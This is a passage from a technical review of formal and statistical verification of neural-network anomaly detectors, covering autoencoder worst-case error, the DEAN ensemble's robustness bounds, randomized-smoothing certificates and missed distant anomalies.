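On the circle, the network achieves this by cutting the loop open at one point. The code rises from 0 to 1 around nearly the whole circle, then has to fall back to 0 across a small gap. As it falls, it passes through every value in between, including the code for the point on the opposite side. Some input in the gap therefore comes out on the far side of the circle, with an error of about 2. This worst-case error is twice that of the constant map, even though the network reconstructs almost every point perfectly.

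Kvalheim and Sontag trained such a network on two interlocking circles in three dimensions. The encoder and decoder each had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, and the bottleneck had one neuron. After training on 500 points from each circle, the errors were small except in two short stretches, where the network had cut the circles open. Other training runs gave different results, and in one the network broke the circles into more pieces than necessary.

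The faster the network's output can change, the narrower the gap can be. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the error changes by at most (1 + L) times the distance between two inputs. With L = 9 and an error of at least 1 at some point on the circle, all points within 0.05 of that point have errors of at least 0.5. With a much larger Lipschitz constant, the fault could be confined to a gap so narrow that no test point falls in it.

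The reach can also underestimate the worst-case error. A tiny semicircular dent in the unit circle reduces the reach to the radius of the dent, but the worst-case error must still be close to 1. Kvalheim and Sontag correct for this by comparing the manifold with a smoother version of itself.

These limits do not always apply to manifolds with edges. A straight segment needs only one code value, because a network can project onto it and copy the position exactly. A closed loop needs two code values, which are enough because a circle fits in a plane. However, *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) warns that adding code values does not guarantee a low worst-case error after training. One test used the rotations of three-dimensional space, each written as a 3 × 3 matrix. These rotations form a three-dimensional manifold that fits in five dimensions, but networks with five code values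 did not reconstruct it well.

Another remedy is to change the shape of the bottleneck, for example by placing the codes on a circle. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) compares such bottlenecks with ordinary ones. But an exact ReLU verifier such as QUGA could not handle a circular bottleneck directly, because scaling a code to lie on a circle is not a piecewise affine operation.

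Real measurements also contain noise, which moves them off the manifold in every direction. If the region allows for this noise by including all points within a distance ρ of the manifold, it contains balls of radius ρ. The original lower bound then applies again, and the worst-case error is at least ρ whatever the manifold's shape.

### Boxes from prototypes, clusters and decision trees

A solver needs a region described by linear inequalities, and nobody knows the data manifold exactly. The simplest option is an equal-sided box around a prototype, a typical signal such as a class average. The box is easy to verify and explain, but its margin is arbitrary and sets a lower limit on the worst-case error. Computing class averages also requires labels. Böing used the labels in his datasets and notes that a clustering algorithm could supply the reference signals without them.

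One can also set the size of the boxes by clustering the training inputs and drawing the smallest box around each cluster. The sides follow the spread of the data, so they usually differ in length, which can lower the floor. But a box includes every combination of values within its limits. If each signal has 35 measurements, a corner of the box has an extreme value at all 35 time steps, even if no real signal does. Böing found that the worst inputs usually lay at corners.

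*AutoSpec* generates boxes automatically and tests them on new data. Its main method trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs by whether one feature is above or below some value. Each path through the tree defines a box, and the labels of the training points inside it determine the permitted outputs. The paper compares this method with a grid of ten intervals per input, boxes around clusters, and rules written by people.

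The published counts show how many new data points fell inside at least one box:

| Task | Inputs | Human rules | Grid | Clusters | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network throughput | 4 | 41.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | none | timed out | 99.1% | 100% |
| Radio beam selection | 4,096 | none | timed out | 23.9% | 100% |

Experts could not write rules for the two larger tasks, so users may not be able to supply a region from their knowledge of the application. The grid method failed because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Clustering needs no labels and worked well with 78 inputs, but with 4,096 inputs even 3,000 boxes missed about three-quarters of the new points.

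The decision tree's high coverage is less useful for autoencoders than it looks. In the beam-selection task, the tree had a maximum depth of 70, so each path restricted at most 70 of the 4,096 inputs. The other inputs could take any value unless the user added limits. We would learn little about realistic inputs from the worst-case error over such a large box. The tree also needs labels to decide where to split.

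*AutoSpec* uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how accurate each specification is on the whole data distribution. The same inequality can measure the coverage of a region without labels. If a share p of n fresh, independent samples falls inside the region, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

p − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.55 percentage points, so 99% coverage in the sample implies at least 98.45% overall. The samples must be separate from those used to set the region's boundaries, and future data must come from the same distribution.

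Böing also describes an "error landscape", a method that avoids choosing one region in advance. It starts with a large region and computes the largest and smallest reconstruction errors there. It then splits the region, and keeps splitting whichever part has the largest difference between the two errors, until the error is nearly uniform within each part. This maps where the autoencoder works well, but it can require a great many verification runs. With 35 inputs and five code values, halving the floor throughout an equal-sided box means cutting the box in half along at least 30 directions, which produces about a billion smaller boxes.

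### Letting another network define the region

Boxes of pixel values are especially poor regions for images. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a network developed by Audi that suggests a car's next position and direction from camera images. When verification covered all possible pixel values, it always found counterexamples, but experts rejected them because they were so unlike real images. It was also impossible to describe "the road bends strongly to the right" with inequalities on pixels.

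A generative model can define a more realistic region. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a variational autoencoder on images from a driving simulator and divided its code space into polytopes, each associated with a steering action. They connected the decoder to the driving network and verified the combined network over those polytopes. They could also include changes in brightness, rotation and blur, which pixel boxes describe badly, by adding altered images to the training data.

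The same approach could test an autoencoder f. If G is the generator's decoder, the verifier would bound the distance between G(z) and f(G(z)) for every code z in a polytope. The region then has no more dimensions than the generator's code. If f's bottleneck is at least that wide, the ball argument no longer gives a lower bound on the worst-case error.

However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce a rare kind of obstacle, images of that obstacle lie outside the region, and f can pass while reconstructing them badly. The problem is worst when G is f's own decoder. If the encoder recovers each code z from G(z), the error is zero over the whole region, no matter how badly f reconstructs real images. A generator trained separately on the same data is better, but it may miss the same kinds of images. Real images also rarely match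 generated ones exactly. For an image at distance d from the nearest generated image, the error can exceed the proved bound by up to (1 + L)d, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f.

Another option is to train a network to detect whether an input belongs to the region. Cheng and colleagues attached a small classifier to a late layer of the driving network and trained it to recognise a property such as a right-hand bend. The verifier then considered only cases in which the classifier detected that property. Under certain assumptions, they could prove that the driving network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests going straight.

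The proof assumes that the classifier is right about every possible input, so it does not cover any inputs that have the property but that the classifier misses. Cheng and colleagues therefore reduce the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an input is of this kind. For some properties, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues also limited the analysis to the range of neuron values seen in training, so a monitor has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves that range during use.

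An autoencoder could also perform the membership test, by accepting inputs whose reconstruction error is at most τ. If we use the same autoencoder that we want to verify, its worst-case error over the accepted region is at most τ by definition, and the proof establishes nothing. With a second autoencoder, the bound no longer holds by definition, but if the two have similar training data and designs, the second may reject exactly the inputs that the first reconstructs badly. It may also accept inputs far from the data, as Bouman and Heskes showed with points on a line.

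If an autoencoder's reconstruction error is at most τ throughout a region, that region cannot contain a ball of radius greater than τ. So if a detector flags inputs whose reconstruction error exceeds τ, every ball of radius greater than τ around an accepted input contains a flagged input. Distance here is measured in the same way as the error.

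## Proving that normal inputs raise no alarm

When the region is small enough, or the detector uses a score other than reconstruction error, a verifier can try to prove that no input in the region raises an alarm. The quantity to bound is the largest anomaly score of a detector D over a region A:

LAS(D, A) = max { Anom(x) : x ∈ A }.

If this maximum is below the threshold τ, the detector classifies every input in A as normal. Böing calls a detector ε-adversarially robust at x* if it classifies every input within an L∞ distance ε of x* as normal.

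Such a proof rules out false alarms only if every input in the ball around x* is normal. If the ball includes an anomaly, the proof guarantees that the detector misses it. The proof also does not show how the detector treats anomalies outside the ball. Bouman and Heskes warn that an autoencoder can fail to detect some of these entirely.

### What the threshold implies

Böing's threshold passes only 80% of the training points. The other 20% raise an alarm even when unaltered, so they cannot serve as the reference point x*. If all the training data are normal and new data resemble them, about one normal input in five causes a false alarm. A bank that checked 10,000 honest payments a day would get about 2,000 false alarms, even if it had a proof of robustness for each of the other 8,000 payments.

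A higher threshold τ would reduce false alarms and make every proof easier, because the largest anomaly score would only have to stay below a larger number. But the detector would also miss more anomalies. A robustness result therefore means little without the threshold and the detection rate at that threshold.

### DEAN, an ensemble of small networks

In 2022, Böing, Klüttermann and Müller applied this specification to DEAN (deep ensemble anomaly detection) in *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*. DEAN combines many small ReLU networks, called submodels, each with a single output. Each submodel f_i receives only a random selection of the input's features, written x̃_i. Training pushes its output towards 1 on normal data by minimizing (f_i(x̃_i) − 1)².

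After training, the average output of f_i on the training data becomes its target q_i, which should be close to 1. The anomaly score is the root mean square of the submodels' deviations from their targets:

Anom(x) = √( (1/m) Σᵢ (f_i(x̃_i) − q_i)² ),

where m is the number of submodels. Averaging keeps one erratic submodel from dominating the score.

A network could meet its training goal by ignoring the input and always returning 1. To prevent this, the 2022 version has no biases, the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums. Without biases, a ReLU network returns 0 when every input is 0, and doubling the input doubles the output, so the network has to learn a combination of features that stays nearly the same across the normal data.

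The lack of biases also limits how robust the detector can be. Suppose every submodel returns its target of 1 for an image x* whose brightest pixel has value 1. Dimming the whole image by 10% changes no pixel by more than 0.1, but every output falls to 0.9 and the anomaly score rises from 0 to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.15, dimming by more than 15% must raise an alarm, so no training method could make this detector robust for an ε above 0.15.

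*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller, 2025) describes a newer version that removes biases only from the output layer, because removing them everywhere restricts the patterns a network can learn. The paper compares this version with 19 other methods on 121 datasets and finds only minor differences from the best competitors. The new output layer uses SELU, an activation function that is not piecewise affine because it is curved for negative inputs. An exact verifier can still handle it because SELU always increases with its input, so the solver only has to find the largest and smallest weighted sums that reach it.

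### The worst-case error of a submodel

For a submodel f with target q, Böing adapts the definition of worst-case error to

wce(f, A) = sup { |q − f(x)| : x ∈ A }.

Because the target is now a constant instead of the input, an over-approximation no longer has to track how the input and output vary together, as it does for an autoencoder, and a low worst-case error no longer conflicts with the bottleneck. The solver's formula is also simpler, since its error part has only two inequalities, f(x) ≥ q + δ and f(x) ≤ q − δ, however many features the submodel uses. As in QUGA, a binary search over δ narrows down the worst-case error.

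Böing gives an example with three inputs and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃)

f(x) = 0.25h₁ + 0.25h₂.

At x* = (1, 2, 1), both neurons equal 2, so f(x*) = 1, which is also the target. When each input can change by up to 0.1, the solver finds a deviation above 0.1 but none above 0.2.

We can find the exact value by hand. Both neurons stay on throughout this box, so there

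f(x) = 0.75x₁ + 0.375x₂ − 0.5x₃.

The output changes most at the corner (1.1, 2.1, 0.9), where x₁ and x₂ are 0.1 higher and x₃ is 0.1 lower. The deviation there is 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.375 + 0.5) = 0.1625.

### Bounds for the whole ensemble

Let w_i be the worst-case error of submodel i on its part of the box around x*. For any input in the box, submodel i deviates from its target by at most w_i. The root mean square can only grow when one of its terms grows, so

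LAS(D, A) ≤ √( (1/m) Σᵢ w_i² ).

If the right-hand side is below τ, no input in the box raises an alarm. The solver handles each submodel separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of submodels and can be split across processors.

The bound is loose when submodels share features, because their worst cases may require different values of the same feature. Suppose two submodels both have the target 1 and, near x* = (1, 1), compute

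f₁(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and f₂(x) = 2x₁ − x₂.

With ε = 0.1, f₁ has its worst-case error of 0.1 at (1.1, 1.1), where both features are high, and f₂ has its worst-case error of 0.3 at (1.1, 0.9). The ensemble bound is √((0.1² + 0.3²)/2), or about 0.224, but no single input produces both errors. The true largest anomaly score is about 0.212, at (1.1, 0.9), where f₁ has no error.

Böing and colleagues test how loose the bound is on a real ensemble by constructing a bad input from the submodels' worst inputs. These worst inputs usually lie at corners of the submodels' boxes, where each feature is either x* + ε or x* − ε. The constructed input gives each feature the value it has in most of the worst inputs that include it. The ensemble's score on this input is a lower bound on the largest anomaly score. If that score exceeds τ, the input causes an actual false alarm.

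The vote can produce a loose lower bound. In the example, both submodels vote for x₁ = 1.1, but their votes for x₂ are tied. Breaking the tie with x₂ = 0.9 gives an input with the true maximum score of 0.212, while x₂ = 1.1 gives a score of only 0.1. Both scores are valid lower bounds on the maximum, but the second is less than half the true value.

### The 2022 result on MNIST

Böing and colleagues trained 1,000 submodels on MNIST digits, each on 32 of the 784 pixels. On average, about 41 submodels used any given pixel, so they could have conflicted often. Yet on all 20 images tested, the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 2% of the score. Böing and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee that the bounds would be this close, and called the result surprising.

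The small gap means the upper bound was nearly exact for those boxes, but the method may not work as well on larger ones. As a box shrinks, both bounds approach the score at its centre, so they agree closely on any small enough box. A harder test would compare the gap with the rise in the score from the centre to the worst input.

### Repairing a detector by removing submodels

If the upper bound is above τ, Böing and colleagues repair the detector by removing the submodel with the largest worst-case error and recalculating the bound. They repeat this until the bound is no higher than τ. The solver does not have to run again, because the worst-case errors of the remaining submodels don't change. For example, if four submodels have worst-case errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the bound is about 0.26. Removing the last submodel lowers it to 0.1.

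The bound can never fall below the smallest worst-case error among the submodels. If that error exceeds τ, the algorithm removes every submodel and the repair fails.

On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.15, repairing the ensemble around one image left 856 of the 1,000 submodels. Böing and colleagues measured detection quality by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The repair barely changed the AUC, and they could have removed more than half of the submodels before it dropped sharply.

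The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it does not measure every effect of the repair. The algorithm keeps τ fixed while it removes the submodels with the largest possible deviations. This probably lowers the scores of many inputs, including anomalies, so some anomalies that exceeded τ before the repair may no longer exceed it. If the user resets τ so that 80% of the training points again fall below it, the new threshold may be too low for the proof to hold.

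The repair also tends to keep submodels that barely respond to their input. Klüttermann and colleagues accept that a submodel in their newer version may occasionally learn to return 1 for every input, because such a submodel adds nothing to the anomaly score. Its worst-case error is zero, so the repair would always keep it. The repair needs no labels, but checking that the remaining ensemble can still detect anomalies requires them.

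### Repairing several points

Repairing the detector around one image also lowered the upper bounds for other images, which suggests that the same submodels cause problems in many places. But to guarantee robustness at several points, the user has to repair the detector at each one in turn.

Böing and colleagues tested repairs on eight tabular datasets, using ten ensembles of 100 submodels for each dataset and 20 reference points for each ensemble. On average, a repair removed fewer than 10% of the submodels. For 90% of the points it removed at most 22%, but a few points required removing far more.

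In the dissertation, Böing reports that an ensemble could be made robust at ten points without losing too many submodels. That result is optimistic because he chose the ten easiest points to repair for each ensemble. Repairing some of the difficult points would have meant losing more than half of the submodels. If the detector has to be reliable on all normal inputs, a user cannot choose only the easy points. Ten repairs also cover only ten small boxes, and new normal inputs may lie outside all of them. Böing concludes that robustness across the whole input space would need more sophisticated algorithms and perhaps a different definition.

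### Comparison with RandNet and DeepSVDD

Böing and colleagues compared DEAN with two other detectors on the eight datasets. RandNet is an ensemble of autoencoders whose anomaly score is the median of their L2 reconstruction errors. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) explains that the autoencoders differ from one another because each has only some of the usual connections between neurons. DeepSVDD is a single network that maps normal data close to a fixed point c, and its score is the L2 distance from the output to c.

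The table gives the AUC of each detector. The last column gives √N, where N is the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | RandNet | DEAN | DeepSVDD | √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pageblocks | 10 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 3.2 |
| segment | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.2 |
| steelplates | 27 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| wbc | 30 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 5.5 |
| satellite | 36 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 6.0 |
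| qsarbiodeg | 39 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 6.2 |
| gasdrift | 128 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 11.3 |
| har | 561 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 23.7 |

RandNet detected anomalies slightly better on average, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.89 for DEAN and 0.88 for DeepSVDD. To compare robustness, Böing and colleagues calculated a change ratio by dividing each detector's upper bound on the largest anomaly score by its threshold. A ratio below 1 proves robustness. DEAN had the lowest ratio on every dataset, often below 1, while RandNet's ratios were more than 100 times higher.

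Part of this difference comes from the choice of distance. The solver can only bound RandNet's L∞ error, so Böing and colleagues multiply that bound by √N to get a bound on the L2 error that RandNet uses as its score. DeepSVDD needs a similar factor of √p, where p is the number of outputs. DEAN's submodels have one output each, so they need no conversion. Böing acknowledges that the method probably overestimates RandNet's largest anomaly score by a wide margin.

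The conversion behind this bias overstates each autoencoder's maximum error by at most a factor of √N, because an L2 error is never smaller than the L∞ error. On the seven datasets where RandNet's verification finished, √N is at most 11.3. Dividing a 100-fold difference by 11.3 still leaves RandNet's bound, relative to its threshold, about nine times DEAN's.

However, the rest of the difference does not prove that RandNet is less robust. RandNet's bound takes the median of errors that may occur at different inputs, so it can be loose for the same reason as DEAN's. Böing and colleagues computed a lower bound for DEAN that shows how much this matters, but they report no lower bound for RandNet.

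The bottleneck also puts autoencoders at a disadvantage. An autoencoder with 128 features and eight code values has a worst-case L2 error of at least about 11ε over a box with margin ε. The threshold depends on the training errors, so an autoencoder that reconstructs the training data well has a low threshold and a high change ratio. The experiment therefore supports the claim that DEAN is easier to verify more strongly than the claim that it is more robust.

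The running times support the same conclusion. DEAN's verification time stayed constant across the datasets because its submodels always had the same size. RandNet's time rose steeply as the number of features grew, and its verification timed out on the dataset with 561 features. DeepSVDD's time rose less steeply. On the smaller datasets, DEAN seems to have been the slowest of the three.

### Certificates from random noise

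Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for detectors that are too large or complex for an exact solver. It builds a new detector from an existing one by adding random noise to the input many times, running the existing detector on each noisy copy, and returning the more common answer. The distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the share of copies classified as normal cannot change much from one input to the other.

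*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the existing detector classifies a share p of the noisy copies of x as normal, where p is more than half. The new detector then classifies every input within an L2 distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p)

as normal. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If p is 84%, the certified radius is about σ, and if p is 99%, it is about 2.3σ.

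The method works for networks of any size and design, but its guarantee applies only to the new, smoothed detector. The guarantee also holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, because the user has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies.

The noise level is harder to choose for anomaly detection than the formula suggests. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies smoothing to a detector of faulty products and warns that strong noise can hide the features that make an input anomalous. It also finds that the certified radius depends heavily on the threshold, and proposes a certified AUC that covers many thresholds.

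### Network intrusions

An L2 ball suits network traffic poorly because a change of 1 means something different for a packet count than for a delay. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns a separate noise level for each feature, so features that can vary more without changing the detector's decision get more noise and a larger certified range. The tested systems include Kitsune, an ensemble of autoencoders that detects intrusions by reconstruction error. *BARS* certifies only inputs that the detector accepts, so for Kitsune the certificates concern false alarms.

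On 1,000 samples from a dataset of attacks by the Mirai malware, the linear version of BARS certified an average radius of 0.341 in 14 seconds, compared with 0.195 in 13 seconds for ordinary smoothing and 0.300 in 14,122 seconds for the verifier α-CROWN. These times cover the search for each sample's largest radius, which took 100 runs of α-CROWN but one of BARS. The radii are also not strictly comparable, because the BARS radius is an average over features that a wide range in a few of them can raise, and because α-CROWN's guarantee applies to the original detector rather than a smoothed version.

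A more general version of BARS reached an average radius of 0.421, but its guarantee is weaker. Its theorem compares the detector's output at x under one noise distribution with its output at the altered input under a second distribution that depends on the alteration. Someone who receives an altered input does not know how it was altered, so they cannot sample noise from the right distribution. The linear version uses the same distribution for both inputs.

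Wang and colleagues also varied the number of autoencoders in Kitsune while keeping its F1 score at about 0.98. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks the detector catches. The average certified radius was 4.55 with two autoencoders, 0.46 with 32 and 2.23 with 100. Splitting a detector into many small networks may make it easier to verify, as it did for DEAN, but does not necessarily make it more robust.

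Smoothing noise can also reduce false alarms directly. When Wang and colleagues retrained CADE, a system that detects new types of traffic, on noisy copies of its normal data, its false-alarm rate fell from 3.5% to 1.9% with no missed detections. They measured these rates on test data, so the results describe typical inputs and, unlike a certificate, don't cover the worst case.

Attackers can also change traffic in ways that no distance between fixed lists of features describes well. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues consider attackers who pad packets, delay them or insert dummy packets. Inserting a packet moves every later packet one place along the sequence, so a small change to the traffic can produce a large L2 distance.

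### Time series

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, smooth the anomaly score instead of the final answer, using the median score of the noisy copies. If the 84th percentile of those scores is at or below the threshold, no input within an L2 distance of σ has a median score above the threshold. The percentile therefore serves the same purpose as DEAN's upper bound on the largest anomaly score.

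They then convert the L2 radius into dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, which aligns two signals by stretching or compressing them in time before comparing them. A heartbeat that starts slightly late can be far from the original in L2 but very close in DTW. The resulting certificates cover both false alarms and attempts to hide an anomaly.

The conversion finds a DTW radius small enough that every signal within it also lies inside the certified L2 ball, so it adds no signals to the guarantee. If the original signal changes quickly, even a slight shift in time can take it outside that ball, and the DTW radius is then zero.

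The table compares these guarantees with the one for DEAN.

| Method | Detector covered | Changes covered | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAN bound, Böing and colleagues | Original ensemble | Up to ε in every feature | Proof, apart from solver errors |
| Linear BARS, Wang and colleagues | Smoothed detector | A ball stretched differently along each feature | Statistical confidence |
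| DTW certificate, Liu and colleagues | Smoothed detector | Up to a certified DTW distance | 99.9% confidence |

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, counting an input as certified if its DTW radius was above zero. On a water-monitoring dataset, they certified 99.5% of inputs for a time-series version of DeepSVDD, with an average radius of 0.189 and no loss of accuracy. On NIPS-TS-SWAN, which has many measurements per time step, they certified only 10.6% of inputs for another detector.

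The number of noisy copies limits how large a radius the paper can justify. Even if all 1,000 copies score below the threshold, 99.9% confidence allows an L2 radius of at most about 2.5σ, or 1.23 at the paper's usual noise level of σ = 0.5. The DTW radius cannot be larger than the L2 radius, yet the paper reports some maximum DTW radii above 2.2 at that noise level. Those maxima need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

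A useless detector can have a high share of certified inputs. On a credit-card dataset, smoothing reduced one detector's F1 score from 0.192 to 0.003 and its AUC from 0.900 to 0.300, which is worse than guessing. Still, 99.9% of the smoothed detector's inputs were certified, because an input is certified whenever its classification is stable, even if that classification is wrong.

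## Proving that anomalies are not missed

When reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score, a detector misses an anomaly because the error is too low. An upper bound on the error cannot rule this out, since the identity map has the lowest upper bound possible and misses everything. To prove that a detector catches every input in a region A, we need a lower bound, and the best one is the smallest error over the region:

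min { dist(x, f(x)) : x ∈ A }.

If this minimum exceeds the threshold τ, the detector flags every input in A.

### Computing the smallest error

Böing computes the smallest error by changing one part of QUGA's formula. For the worst-case error, the formula asks for an input with at least one coordinate that differs from the output by more than ε. The changed version asks for an input whose coordinates all lie within ε of the output. For the toy network, the error part becomes

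x₁ − y₁ < ε ∧ y₁ − x₁ < ε ∧ x₂ − y₂ < ε ∧ y₂ − x₂ < ε.

If the formula is satisfiable, the smallest error is below ε. If it is unsatisfiable, every input in the region has an error of at least ε. A binary search over ε then narrows down the smallest error, as before.

The toy network's neuron is on throughout the box where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to −0.5. In this box, the second coordinates of the input and output differ by 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. At (0.5, −0.5), both coordinates differ by exactly 1.5, so the smallest error in the box is 1.5. A detector with τ = 1.2 therefore flags every point in the box.

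Replacing "or" with "and" also makes the search easier. Once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, the remaining conditions are linear inequalities that must all hold, so one linear program is enough to check each activation pattern. An autoencoder with 35 inputs and five ReLU neurons needs at most 32 linear programs, compared with up to 2,240 for the worst-case error.

A lower bound on the L∞ error is also a lower bound on the L2 error, but it is much weaker for a detector that averages squared errors over N coordinates, because an L∞ error of at least w guarantees only that the average is at least w²/N.

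### Error landscapes

Böing's error landscapes divide the input space into parts with nearly uniform error. Building one requires both the largest and the smallest error in each part, and the user must choose where to cut. Cuts parallel to the axes give boxes that are easy to describe. Cutting midway between the inputs with the largest and smallest errors is meant to produce fewer parts.

If we only want to know what a detector flags, we can stop splitting a part as soon as all its errors lie on one side of τ. With τ = 1.2, the toy network accepts the whole quarter of its square where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, because the errors there run from 0 to 1. In the opposite quarter they run from 0 to 3, so we split it again:

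| x₁ | x₂ | Errors | Result for τ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 1.5 to 3 | all flagged |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 1 to 2.5 | split again |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.5 | 1 to 2.5 | split again |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 1.5 | split again |

Böing also describes how to map the accepted inputs by repeatedly searching for new ones and enlarging a region to include them. He expects this region to be bounded in most cases because the training data are bounded, but for some very simple autoencoders it is unbounded.

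### How a distant anomaly escapes

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, so the training data lie close to the line x₁ = x₂ within the square [−1, 1]². A linear autoencoder with one code value can project each input onto the line:

f(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2).

The network's L∞ error is |x₁ − x₂|/2. A normal input with a little noise, such as (0.5, 0.4), has an error of 0.05. The input (100, 100) has an error of 0, so the detector ranks it as more normal than almost all of the training data. The worst-case error over the square is 1, the lowest possible there for any autoencoder with one code value.

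A ReLU network can do the same thing:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), f(x₁, x₂) = (h/2 − 1, h/2 − 1).

The neuron is on throughout the square, so the network computes the same projection. For (100, 100), h is 202 and the output is again (100, 100). For (−100, −100), the neuron is off and the output is (−1, −1), which gives an error of 99. A few tests with very low readings would suggest that the detector works, although it misses equally extreme high ones.

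Larger ReLU networks have the same weakness because their outermost affine pieces extend to infinity. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input moving away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters one affine piece and stays in it. The paper uses this to show that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident far from the training data in almost every direction.

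For an autoencoder, let v be the direction and let Ux + B be the function on the final piece. At the input tv, the difference between output and input is

t(Uv − v) + B,

so the error grows in proportion to t unless Uv = v. The projection satisfies this equation exactly for v = (1, 1). A trained network probably won't, but it can come close. If Uv = 0.99v, B = 0 and v has length 1, the error is 1% of the distance travelled, and a detector with τ = 0.5 accepts inputs up to 50 units away. The accepted region is then bounded, as Böing expects, but it may reach far beyond the data.

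The decoder's range, the set of all outputs it can produce, gives a simpler way to see which anomalies can be missed. Since f(x) always lies in the range, the reconstruction error is at least the distance from x to the range, so an anomaly more than τ away from it cannot be missed. For the projection, the range is the entire line, so anomalies on the line can be missed. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) likewise attributes missed anomalies to a learned range that is too broad. It also identifies an opposite failure, in which the network loses directions that matter only to one part of the normal data.

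### Evidence from trained autoencoders

Bouman and Heskes prove that principal component analysis (PCA), which projects every input onto the few directions in which the data vary most, can miss distant anomalies. For any distance δ, they construct an input that is more than δ from all the training data and has zero error. They start from the projection of an outermost training point and move outwards within the subspace spanned by these directions. Projection leaves every input in this subspace unchanged, and the subspace extends indefinitely. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum uses the same subspace, so the proof also applies to it. For ReLU networks, they prove the failure only for data on a line and otherwise rely on experiments.

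In two dimensions, small ReLU networks trained on clusters of 100 points reconstructed some areas far outside the data almost perfectly, including the gap between clusters when there were two. Sigmoid networks did better because their neurons level off for very high and very low inputs. With one cluster, the sigmoid network's low-error area ended where the data did, but with two clusters, a strip of low error appeared between them.

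Bouman and Heskes then trained an autoencoder with two code values on MNIST images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes and looked for images that the network would reconstruct well. One resembled none of the three digits, yet its loss was 0.014, while every training image had a loss of at least 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with a loss of 0.022, lower than its lowest training loss of 1.61. All pixel values stayed between 0 and 1, so restricting inputs to a bounded range does not prevent missed anomalies.

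These images show that such anomalies exist, but not how often real anomalies resemble them. One low-loss area at the edge of the 1s contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept. The failures also varied with the choice of digits and the random starting weights. In some runs, a low-loss area disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next.

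*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) reports that, on real recordings, reconstruction error was poor at recognising movements unlike those in the training data. The researchers suspect this is because many of the unfamiliar recordings showed people standing still, and a nearly flat signal is easy to reconstruct. They instead measured how isolated each code was from its neighbours. Bouman and Heskes warn that this can also fail, because many different inputs share each code, so an anomaly may have the same code as a normal input.

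They advise users to search a trained network for such anomalies, using gradient methods if there are too many code values for a grid. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there are none. A solver can prove that a given region contains none, but a network with an unsuitable design will fail the test.

### A bottleneck made of intervals

DiffInt, a network that Diop and Plantevit introduced in September 2026, is designed to give distant inputs a high error. It scales every feature to between −1 and 1, then passes the input to a bottleneck of 200 boxes, each with a learned interval for every feature. A feature's membership in an interval is close to 1 when its value is well inside the interval and falls smoothly towards 0 outside it. For each box, DiffInt multiplies the memberships of all the features, then divides the product by the sum of the products for all boxes. The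 resulting 200 code values are never negative and add up to 1. The anomaly score is the absolute reconstruction error averaged over the features.

Far outside the intervals, the code hardly depends on the input. Beyond the upper end c of an interval, the membership of a feature with value x shrinks roughly like e^(−(x−c)/T), where T controls how soft the edge is. Increasing x multiplies the membership for every box by the same factor, and dividing by the total cancels that factor. The code therefore approaches a value f₀ that depends only on whether each feature is too high or too low. The decoder g returns nearly the same output, g(f₀), for all these inputs.

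Diop and Plantevit turn this into a lower bound on the score. With d features,

score(x) ≥ ‖x − g(f₀)‖₁/d − Lκ/√d.

Here L is a bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant and κ is a bound on the distance between the code of x and f₀. If d = 2, g(f₀) = (0, 0), L = 1 and κ = 0.1, the input (0.9, 0.9) has a score of at least 0.9 − 0.07 = 0.83.

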